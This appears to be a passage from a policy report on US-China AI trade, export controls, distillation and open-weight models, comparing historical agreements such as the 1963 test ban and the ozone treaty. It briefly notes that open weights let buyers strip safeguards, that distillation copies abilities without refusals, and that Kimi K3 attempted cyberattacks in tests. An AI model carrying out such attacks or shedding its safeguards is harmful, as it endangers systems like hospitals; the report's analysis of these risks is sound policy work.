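The effect could appear under the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must then assess and reduce that risk, even if the model's weights are open. The largest Chinese models took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), so some of them appear to exceed the threshold.

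Good evidence would be a test that a Chinese developer adopted for European customers and then also used in China. The safety measures of 2026 don't provide such evidence. Z.ai and Moonshot both said they introduced theirs because of their models' hacking abilities. Foreign customers may have played some part, but neither company mentioned a foreign rule in its explanation.

The clearest case of foreign buyers changing a Chinese company's behaviour is Z.ai's move to open models, after it kept its flagship model closed in 2024. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) quotes Li Zixuan, a product director at the company, on why it changed. One reason was the fame that DeepSeek won with an open model. Another was that American customers "just don't accept your API", the connection through which a customer's software uses a model on the developer's servers.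 Buyers who didn't trust a Chinese company with their data could run an open model themselves, but they could also remove its safeguards.

Licence terms have loosened too. Alibaba limited some versions of its 2024 models to research, and DeepSeek restricted large-scale commercial use of its V3 model. In 2025 both companies moved to licences that allow almost any use. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) finds that the success of such models put pressure on other developers to release openly, including Baidu, whose chief executive had been one of China's strongest advocates of closed models. Foreign customers wanted models they could control and alter, and Chinese developers competed to provide them.

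Some Chinese scholars expect rules to spread in the other direction. Zhang Huibin, a law professor whom Cheung and Wang quote, expects countries that build on Chinese models to come to accept the Chinese standards that accompany them, which he calls "using technology to carry rules." Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that China's standards body has started drafting rules on how developers release and reuse open models. But it also reports that people who inspected the configuration files of Rakuten AI 3.0, Japan's largest model, found that it was built on DeepSeek's V3. Developers can evidently adopt a Chinese model without saying so, and nothing obliges them to adopt Chinese rules with it.

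### Distillation

Distillation gives American developers a reason to refuse foreign customers altogether, because a paying customer may be collecting the model's answers to train a competing one. The copy learns only what the answers contain. Someone copying a model for its coding ability will ask coding questions and won't collect refusals to answer questions about nerve agents, so the copy may have the original's abilities without its safeguards.

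American officials complained of "industrial-scale" campaigns before the Beijing summit and of "malicious" distillation in September. China's Foreign Ministry had denied in April that Chinese companies had done anything wrong, calling such claims "utterly groundless," according to Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026). By October there was a different argument, in defense of distillation itself. Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* describes a Chinese claim that banning distillation is an unfair trading practice.

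The best evidence would be the American companies' own records of what each account asked their models. A company can notice thousands of accounts sending similar questions around the clock, but it may struggle to connect them to a particular laboratory, since a buyer can go through resellers. Outsiders can compare two models' answers, but similarities prove little because the internet is full of AI-written text, and a model trained on it can end up resembling another by accident.

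American AI companies stand to gain from the accusation, but the Foreign Ministry's denial is weak evidence too, because its spokesman is unlikely to know what engineers at each company have done. Distillation is cheap, useful to a laboratory short of chips and hard to prove, so it very probably happens. The officials' adjectives don't show how much of China's progress depends on it.

Beijing now worries about losing technology as well. In July 2026 Chinese officials discussed making the theft or leak of Chinese AI technology an offence under the National Security Law, according to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026). This in principle gives the two governments a shared interest in rules against copying, but each has tried to protect only its own companies.

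### The June suspension of Anthropic's models

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls that blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, RANE reports. Báo Quảng Ninh's *Trung Quốc siết chặt xuất khẩu công nghệ trí tuệ nhân tạo* says the stated reason was national security and that Washington later lifted the restrictions. Nolan's *Zhipu Shipped a 1M Open-Weight Frontier on Huawei Silicon* says Anthropic had to switch off both models for every customer, including Americans. That claim comes from a minor site, but if it is right, Anthropic probably had no quick way to tell which users were foreign.

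Competitors took advantage of the episode. A Japanese laboratory, Sakana, advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". The American defence contractor Palantir urged customers to use open-weight models so that they could control their own fate. Lawfare, which describes both cases, argues that the suspension damaged trust in American companies and that this trust will be hard to rebuild. Most of this evidence is marketing, so it doesn't show how many customers left.

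The suspension is a poor example for anyone who hopes to use access to AI models as leverage. Washington excluded people by nationality, so foreign hospitals that used the models carefully lost access along with foreign hackers. Customers learned that good behaviour would not protect their access. They also learned that open models were safer to depend on because nobody could switch them off, and most of the leading open models are Chinese.

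### China's export controls on models

Four months later, Beijing proposed controls of its own. On October 16 the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of restricted exports, 23 of them in AI. According to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, the draft would ban exports of six of the AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17. Companies had until November 15 to comment. The changes were still a draft on November 20, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), but exporters have had to register transfers of these technologies since the announcement.

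The proposed bans cover AI that writes and disguises malicious code well enough to attack critical systems, and models trained on what China classifies as "core data". A licence would be necessary to export the core technology of a large model, including its weights and source code, if the model meets any one of three conditions:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ operations. ChinaTalk reports that no released Chinese model had reached this by late October.
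- It has at least two trillion parameters. Four Chinese models do, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max.
- It ranks in the world's top ten for overall performance, usage, training efficiency or some other measure.

The size condition will soon matter more. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Alibaba plans models with five to ten trillion parameters. Companies have a reason to make their technology public before the catalogue takes effect, because the draft exempts technology that is already public.

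How a model reaches foreigners also matters. The table shows what the Commerce Ministry told reporters about a model that meets one of the conditions, and whether the developer could stop a dangerous user.

| How foreigners get the model | Treatment under the draft | Can the developer cut them off later? |
|---|---|---|
| Through an app, website or API | No licence | Yes |
| By downloading weights that the developer newly publishes | Automatic licence | No |
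| From a copy on the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible | Yes |
| From a copy on a customer's servers abroad | Licence | Not reliably |
| By downloading weights that are already public | No licence | No |

Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, headlined its analysis of the rules "not the end of open weight", and the draft supports that reading. The ministry says automatic licences would let exports go ahead almost as soon as a company reports them. etnet's *玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026) relays a report that within a week DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed their open releases and foreign licensing. The report came from a state broadcaster's commentary account, which had reason to reassure people.

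Officials who grant licences automatically could later stop doing so. In *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, Colville asks whether the licensing system will be extra paperwork or a new means of control. It could start as paperwork and become a means of control after a serious incident.

### Whether the controls are about safety

Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that the Commerce Ministry says it wants to keep AI under human control and to stop "non-state actors" from obtaining technology that could attack sensitive systems. The items on malicious code and on finding software vulnerabilities fit this aim, and they concern the same danger that brought Washington to the AI talks in May.

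Much of the rest of China's AI export order is hard to explain as a way to prevent misuse. The Indian Express' *China’s AI export order is a switch, not a wall* points out that the list includes chip designs and methods for running large clusters of chips, which carry no risk of misuse. The registration rule also covers deals that put Chinese technology under foreign control. ChinaTalk connects this to Manus, a Chinese start-up that moved to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta. A Chinese security review then led to the deal's reversal.

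The treatment of open weights is even harder to explain by safety alone. Nobody can take back published weights, yet the draft makes publishing them easier than installing the same model for one known customer. The exemption for APIs is easier to explain by safety, since a developer can watch for misuse on its own servers. It may also be meant as commercial leverage, as The Indian Express suggests, because users who rent access stay dependent on a Chinese supplier.

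None of the AI items in Akin's summary of the list concerns help with biological or chemical weapons, although the same draft would ban exports of techniques for making pathogens more dangerous. Safety is one of the measures that count, so a model could need a licence because it ranks among the world's ten safest. Officials seem to have written the large-model entry mainly to identify valuable technology.

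### Why open weights complicate the bargain

People can download open models without buying them. Just Security reports that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on the platform Hugging Face over the past year, while Meinhardt and colleagues give 17.1% for the year to August 2025. The two figures may not use the same method, but the growth is clearly large. A foreign government can stop its agencies from paying a Chinese supplier, but it has much less influence over a developer that gives its model away and keeps no record of who downloads it.

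Chinese developers and Beijing both gain from releasing free models. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that these models earn China goodwill and bring customers to its cloud companies. Free models also attract investors and talent to start-ups that lack the chips to serve many users themselves. Moonshot and Alibaba have also begun asking outside companies that host their largest models for a share of the revenue. These contracts could include safety terms, such as a duty to keep certain filters on, but they would not bind a criminal who runs a private copy.

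Both countries are exposed to that criminal. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in British and American tests, and someone in a third country could use such a model to attack a hospital in Ohio or Chengdu. Webster gives several reasons why Beijing has tolerated the risk. Running the best models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware, and an attacker also needs skill. Chinese experts also told him that American developers are ahead and would probably encounter any extraordinary danger first, which would give China time to block its own releases.

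This last argument works only if the danger becomes public and appears in a closed American model before it appears in an open Chinese one, because a warning can't help with weights that are already released. The hardware argument is also weaker than it sounds, since an attacker can rent computing power for a few hours instead of buying hardware.

Chinese scholars have proposed stricter rules for more capable open models. Cheung and Wang report that Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers of rules at a meeting convened by the Supreme People's Court in May 2026. Developers would only have to file basic models with the authorities. Frontier models would face export controls and a security assessment, and developers would generally not publish technology that bears on national security. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that nobody may publish, including any that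 could help someone work out how to synthesise biological or chemical weapons.

The October draft resembles Chen's middle tier without the security assessment, because the licence for open release would be automatic. Huang's list would be much closer to a safety rule, and American officials who worry about bioweapons would have little reason to object to its purpose. But neither proposal is law. Kendra Schaefer's analysis for Trivium suggests that a major security incident could change Beijing's position, and that China might then block model releases instead of sharing what had happened. That would prevent dangerous releases but defeat the purpose of the incident channel.

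American policy has focused on where a model comes from. According to Lawfare, seven senators urged the Commerce Department to scrutinise Chinese models, citing the programme that removed Huawei equipment from American networks, and a defence bill required DeepSeek's models to be removed from Pentagon systems within 30 days. Another Lawfare article argues that punishing Chinese laboratories would help American AI companies but probably hurt the wider economy, which benefits from cheap models.

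The Pentagon has sound security reasons to keep out a rival's software. As a general policy, though, a ban by country of origin gives Z.ai no incentive to test more carefully, because it would exclude the company's models however well they were tested. A rule that admitted any model that passed a bioweapons test would create that incentive, but the rule would be hard to enforce against downloads. Cheung and Wang note that Washington has no legal tool for controlling weights that a developer has already published.

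### Matching restrictions

So far, the trade in models has produced matching restrictions and very little convergence on safety. Each government has claimed the power to decide which foreigners may have its country's best models, and each accuses the other of using that power for advantage. Beijing may not have copied Washington's June order, since Chinese officials were already working on their draft in the first half of the year. But the ministry says it referred to international practice, and the draft's threshold of 10²⁶ operations matches the one in President Biden's 2023 order and a California safety law.

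The shared number brings the two sets of rules slightly closer, but this happened because regulators read each other's rules, not because companies were trying to please customers. California uses the number to decide which developers must meet its safety requirements, while China would use it to decide which ones need permission to export.

China's registration system could do more for safety than the government seems to have intended. Before transferring a technology, companies must now tell the Commerce Ministry who will receive it and what the recipient will use it for. The ministry could also ask whether the company has tested its model to see if it could help someone make biological weapons, and withhold the automatic licence from any company that hasn't. The ministry could do this without Washington's agreement, and foreigners could see whether Chinese developers started publishing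 their test results.

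## What earlier agreements between rivals show about trade and fear

Rivals have reached agreements without much trade, and heavy trade has not always kept them talking. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union, which hardly traded with each other, agreed to limit nuclear tests and to set up an emergency line between their capitals. In 2023 the United States and China traded on an enormous scale, yet China's defence minister refused a phone call from his American counterpart. Trade seems to have helped when countries made it conditional on conduct, as in a 2015 pledge against commercial hacking and the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

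| Case | What brought the parties to agree | Trade between them | Did trade depend on conduct? | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet hotline and test ban, 1963 | Fear of war, of fallout and of other countries getting the bomb | Very little | No | Yes, but testing moved underground |
| US-China pledge on commercial hacking, 2015 | Exposure, indictments and the threat of sanctions | Heavy | Yes, through the threat | Break-ins fell; compliance is disputed |
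| China's entry into the Montreal Protocol, 1991 | A fund for poorer countries and a ban on trade with non-members | Growing | Yes | Mostly |
| US-China military talks and crisis lines | Earlier agreements to keep in touch | Heavy | No | Not in 2022 or 2023 |

### The test ban and the hotline

McGuire attributes the 1963 agreements mostly to the Cuban Missile Crisis. In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and within ten months they had signed the Hotline Agreement and the Limited Test Ban Treaty. McGuire writes that their nuclear negotiations had produced "zero substantive results" before the crisis. He thinks China is harder to negotiate with partly because its leaders have never been through a similar crisis.

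*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) uses declassified American records to trace the ban to the 1950s, when people around the world became afraid of radioactive fallout. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958. One American test in 1954 contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

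Much of the work on a test ban was done before the Cuban crisis. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides met in Geneva and worked out how to detect nuclear tests. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could pick up 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. All three countries stopped testing that autumn and did not start again for almost three years. By the spring of 1960, their negotiators had agreed on the outline of a treaty and had left their leaders to decide how many inspections to allow and how long to suspend small underground tests.

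Two other crises had set that work back. On May 1, 1960, the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the chance of an agreement at that month's summit in Paris disappeared. In September 1961, during a confrontation over Berlin, Khrushchev resumed testing and Kennedy followed. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

So fear pushed the two governments apart twice, in the U-2 and Berlin crises, before it brought them together after the Cuban crisis. One plausible reason is that the Cuban crisis made both leaders fear the same thing, a nuclear war that neither wanted, while the earlier crises made each more suspicious of the other. If that is right, an AI disaster would not necessarily lead to cooperation. American and Chinese officials in 2026 mostly described each other's models as the threat, which is more like the suspicion during the Berlin crisis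 than the shared fear during the Cuban one.

Even after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections to verify a nuclear test ban. The Americans had once wanted 20 a year and came down to eight or ten, and Kennedy was willing to consider five or six. Khrushchev offered two or three. He later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". This casts some doubt on the idea that a country far behind in AI would accept checks more readily. It might refuse them to hide how far behind it was.

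The negotiators got around the problem by leaving underground tests, which were the hardest to detect, out of the ban. Until the late spring of 1963, Khrushchev had rejected a ban that allowed underground testing. He changed his position after secret messages between the leaders and a conciliatory speech by Kennedy in June improved relations. The final talks in Moscow took only 21 days, according to ADST (2016), a collection of American diplomats' recollections.

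Both governments also worried about other countries. Kennedy wanted to stop China from building a bomb, and the Soviets feared a nuclear-armed West Germany. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the Soviet ambassador that both their governments would be better off if none of these other countries had nuclear weapons. The American and Chinese interest in keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists is similar. But terrorists take no part in negotiations, whereas China in 1963 was a government that saw the treaty as directed against it and went on to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere anyway.

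The hotline was simpler, and the crisis seems to have mattered more to it. According to *Hot Line Agreements*, a history on the Federation of American Scientists website, both governments had proposed better communication before October 1962, but the Soviets offered it only as part of a plan for complete disarmament. That December the United States proposed a direct link as a separate measure, and the two governments signed an agreement on June 20, 1963. The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* calls the timing "no coincidence".

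Washington used the hotline in the 1967 Arab-Israeli war to prevent the Soviets from misreading the movements of American ships, and it was used again in the 1973 war. The two governments modernised it three times. The Americans thought it unnecessary to list in advance every situation in which a leader might use it, and that worked because neither side had a duty to do so. If the 2026 incident channel obliged governments to report their own failures, it would need to define more clearly when they must use it.

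Trade can't explain any of this. The United States had restricted exports to communist countries since 1949. Around the time of the treaty, Time magazine reported that trade between the Soviet bloc and all non-communist countries was worth $9 billion a year, or about 6% of world trade, and little of it was American. Burr and Montford write that Moscow tried to link the test ban to other issues, including a non-aggression pact, but they don't list trade among them.

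Some Western manufacturers hoped that the treaty would bring them Soviet orders, and trade did follow. On October 9, 1963, two months after the signing, Kennedy announced that private dealers could sell surplus American wheat to the Soviet Union (Kennedy, *The President's News Conference*, 1963). West Germany's chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, complained that the West should have demanded the removal of the Berlin Wall first (The Press, *U.S. Ready To Sell Wheat To Soviet*, 1963), but Kennedy set no such condition. By the following year, Time reported, dealers had sold the Soviets 1.7 million tons for about $135 million, short of the 2.5 million tons originally planned.

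The treaty ended atmospheric testing by the countries that signed it, but underground tests continued for three more decades, as the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* notes. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff, who had wanted to keep testing everywhere, supported the treaty on conditions that included further testing.

An AI agreement modeled on the test ban would cover what outsiders can see. Other countries can detect fallout, and anyone can download published weights, but a secret training run is harder to detect, like an underground test. A rule against publishing dangerous models might therefore hold while companies kept building them for their own use. AI is also harder to limit because limits would reduce private companies' sales, while governments owned the bombs and lost no customers when they stopped testing. The test ban also took five years to negotiate, and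 AI developers might release several generations of models in that time.

### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

On September 25, 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal trade secrets for its companies. Both governments remained free to spy for military and political reasons.

The United States had been increasing pressure on China over commercial hacking for more than a year. In May 2014 it indicted five Chinese army officers, the first time it had charged another government's personnel with such crimes. In April 2015 Obama authorised sanctions on people and organisations involved in serious cyberattacks, and by late summer newspapers were reporting that his officials had begun preparing such sanctions against Chinese targets. A week before Xi's visit, Obama told American business leaders that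 the planned measures would put "significant strains" on the relationship if the problem continued. This was a narrow form of conditional trade, since it threatened the people and companies responsible for hacking and left most trade alone.

Chinese break-ins then became much rarer, but the fall had started before the pledge. The best data come from the American security company FireEye, whose *Redline Drawn* (2016) covers 72 groups it suspected of working in China or for Chinese state interests. FireEye identified 262 network break-ins by these groups since early 2013, 182 of them in the United States. It recorded more than 70 in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016).

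FireEye dates the start of the decline to the middle of 2014, over a year before Obama and Xi made their promise. Both the promise and the sanctions order came too late to have started it. The indictments fit the timing better, but so do several other possible causes. Xi was bringing the army's hackers under central control, and his campaign against corruption made it riskier for officers to use state resources for private business. Security companies had also begun to publish detailed accounts of Chinese hacking. In a Reuters article carried by NDTV, FireEye's Kevin Mandia said the threat of sanctions was one of several influences.

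FireEye has reason to emphasise public exposure, because its own 2013 report on a Chinese army unit was the most famous example. But a company that sells protection from hackers gains little by reporting that there are fewer of them. A more serious limitation is that FireEye mainly sees what happens to its customers, and a group that had learned to hide better would look like one that had stopped.

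Counting break-ins also doesn't settle whether China kept the pledge, because that depends on why the hackers broke in. The pledge allows taking files for military use but not to help a company. FireEye describes groups that collected files on navigation technology, which could serve either purpose. In the spring of 2016, three groups broke into four companies in the semiconductor business, but FireEye saw no theft.

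Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that China appeared to be keeping its pledge, though a senior American official said it was too early to declare full compliance. In December 2018, the US Justice Department charged two Chinese men over a long hacking campaign that it said violated the pledge. China denied the accusation. Kimmel (2026) calls the agreement "short-lived and unenforceable" because neither country trusts the other to judge intent.

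Of the four cases, this one comes closest to passing all three parts of the test for whether trade changed a government's behaviour. The threat depended on conduct, victims could often see that conduct, and Chinese officials had reason to believe that Washington would act. The case is weaker on timing, because the decline began before the sanctions threat. The threat may have helped secure the pledge and perhaps prolonged the decline, but it could not have started it.

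Beijing also gave up less than it would in an agreement to limit AI. It could stop stealing for companies and keep spying for the army, whereas a cap on training would restrict both civilian and military models. The closest equivalent to that commercial theft today is distillation. If the American accusations are right, private companies do it, so to stop it Beijing would have to control them as well as its own agencies. FireEye already doubted that the Chinese government directed all 72 groups, some of which may have been contractors or criminals.

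### How China joined the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 requires its members to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators. Article 4, as reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1987 Montreal Protocol* (2019), bars members from trading these chemicals, or products that contain them, with countries that have not joined. The OECD considered this use of trade restrictions novel.

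Chinese ministries disagreed about whether to join the Montreal Protocol, according to Zhao and Ortolano's *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, which draws partly on interviews with officials. The Ministry of Chemical Industry feared that factories, many of them newly built, would close. The State Planning Commission thought China lacked the money and technology to replace the chemicals. The Ministry of Light Industry, which supervised refrigerator makers, wanted to join because the manufacturers otherwise could not export refrigerators made with CFCs to member countries. China also imported 40% of the CFCs it used in 1991.

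The trade ban was not enough to bring China in. China's ministries agreed that the country would not sign until the treaty guaranteed help for developing countries, and China and India lobbied for a fund. They had leverage because both could have greatly increased their production of CFCs. In 1990 the members agreed to create the fund, and China ratified the amended treaty in June 1991. Thirteen developing countries joined between the decision to create the fund and a meeting in 1991, according to UNEP's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*.

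Zhao and Ortolano call the fund the dominant incentive, and the timing supports them, since China stayed out while the trade ban was the only incentive. The ban may still have mattered, because refrigerator exports gave one ministry a reason to argue for joining, while the fund addressed other ministries' objections to the cost. China also wanted to appear responsible abroad, which was easier on ozone than on climate change because acting on ozone cost much less.

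The money took time to produce results. In 1996 China's production of the chemicals was 94% above its own goal, and its use of them was 65% above. More than 1,000 small foam makers had received nothing from the fund, and many had never heard of it. Industrial ministries had a reason to overstate their factories' use, because higher figures could bring in more money. From 1997 the government had local environmental offices collect data and inspect factories, and the fund began to pay for whole industries a year at a time if China met its annual targets. By the end of 1999 China had met the treaty's first binding limits on CFCs and on halons, which are used in fire extinguishers.

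There were later violations. In 2019 scientists used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace a large part of a global rise in emissions of one banned CFC to eastern China. Outsiders could discover this because the gas escaped into the air.

The ozone fund is an imperfect model for trading chips for safety commitments. The fund paid for substitutes, so each payment reduced the danger, whereas a shipment of advanced chips would add to the ability that an AI agreement was supposed to limit. The fund's yearly payments are a better model, because they resemble renting chips to a developer for as long as it meets agreed conditions.

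AI would be easier to supervise than CFCs in one respect, because the two governments would have to watch a small number of frontier developers rather than thousands of factories. But no country gained a military advantage by making CFCs, and manufacturers could replace them and still sell refrigerators. An AI company that gave up its most capable model would have no equivalent product to sell. China also took about four years to join the ozone treaty and eight more to meet its first binding limits, which would be far too slow for AI.

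### The talks Beijing suspended and the call it refused

China's statement *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022) lists eight kinds of contact with the United States that China stopped on August 5, 2022, days after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. China cancelled three sets of military talks, including meetings on safety at sea, and suspended work on climate change, drugs, transnational crime, legal assistance and illegal migration.

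China had its own interests in several of these subjects, and climate change and drugs had nothing to do with Taiwan. The list suggests that Beijing will give up useful technical cooperation to express anger about something else. Trade with the United States was not on the list. Stopping trade would have hurt Chinese exporters at once, while suspending talks did little harm that anyone would notice soon. Heavy trade therefore did not protect the other contacts, and may even have made them the obvious thing to cut.

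The following February, American fighter jets shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Washington called it a spy balloon, and Beijing said it was a weather balloon blown off course. CNN (2023) reported that Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his counterpart, Wei Fenghe, right after the shootdown, and that China declined. Kimmel says Austin tried to use the Defense Telephone Link, which the two countries had set up for crises.

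China's defence ministry said that by using force the United States had "failed to create a proper atmosphere" for a conversation, according to The Hindu, and did not blame a technical fault. China Daily carried the same explanation. American officials think a hotline is most necessary in a crisis, whereas the ministry treated the call as something the other side had to earn. The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* cites security experts who see this as a basic difference in how the two governments think about hotlines.

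The balloon episode is an imperfect guide to an AI incident. Austin was calling to discuss an American attack on a Chinese aircraft, and Wei may have expected a lecture. If Washington called to warn that an American AI agent was loose in Chinese networks, it would be offering information that Beijing badly needed. Washington might then be more reluctant to call than Beijing would be to answer, because it would have to admit a failure.

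Refusing a call is more dangerous during an AI incident, because an AI agent could keep spreading quickly while officials decide whether to talk. The balloon was already down when Austin asked for his call. The US-Soviet hotline suggests a partial remedy. It carried written messages, which each government had promised to deliver promptly to its leader, so a warning could arrive even if nobody wanted to talk. An AI incident channel could work the same way, with technical staff on duty to receive warnings.

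At their Woodside summit in November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to restore the military contacts that Beijing had suspended. The meeting also led to the Geneva talks on AI. No major trade deal accompanied the summit, and the United States had just tightened its chip controls.

### How far four cases can support a conclusion about trade

The 1963 agreements and the suspended talks are good evidence, respectively, that rivals can limit a dangerous technology without trading much and that heavy trade does not protect cooperation on other subjects. The evidence that conditional trade works is weaker. It comes from the hacking pledge and the ozone treaty, and both have strong alternative explanations. The decline in hacking began before the threat of sanctions, and China joined the ozone treaty only after it was promised money.

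The cases also don't show that fear works better than trade. Fear of war helped bring about the 1963 test ban, but earlier crises had wrecked the same negotiations, and even the Cuban missile crisis did not lead to a ban on all tests. McGuire himself rejects waiting for a similar AI crisis as a gamble on disaster. Scientists gave the early warnings about ozone. Tang Xiaoyan of Peking University began studying the problem in 1984, and her work helped persuade the Chinese government to send observers to the negotiations two years later.

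Four cases are far too few to separate all these causes, and they are not a random sample. Three ended in famous agreements, so the comparison leaves out most of the times when governments were frightened or threatened sanctions and no agreement followed. The cases also differ in many ways besides trade. The hotline and the hacking pledge each involved two governments, while the ozone treaty had dozens of members, most of them not China's rivals. A different choice of cases could easily make conditional trade look more or less effective.

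These agreements are least useful as a guide to chips. The United States did not sell the Soviet Union parts for nuclear weapons, and the hacking pledge concerned secrets that American companies did not want to sell. Only the ozone agreement restricted something that other countries had been selling to China, and CFCs did not make China a stronger rival.
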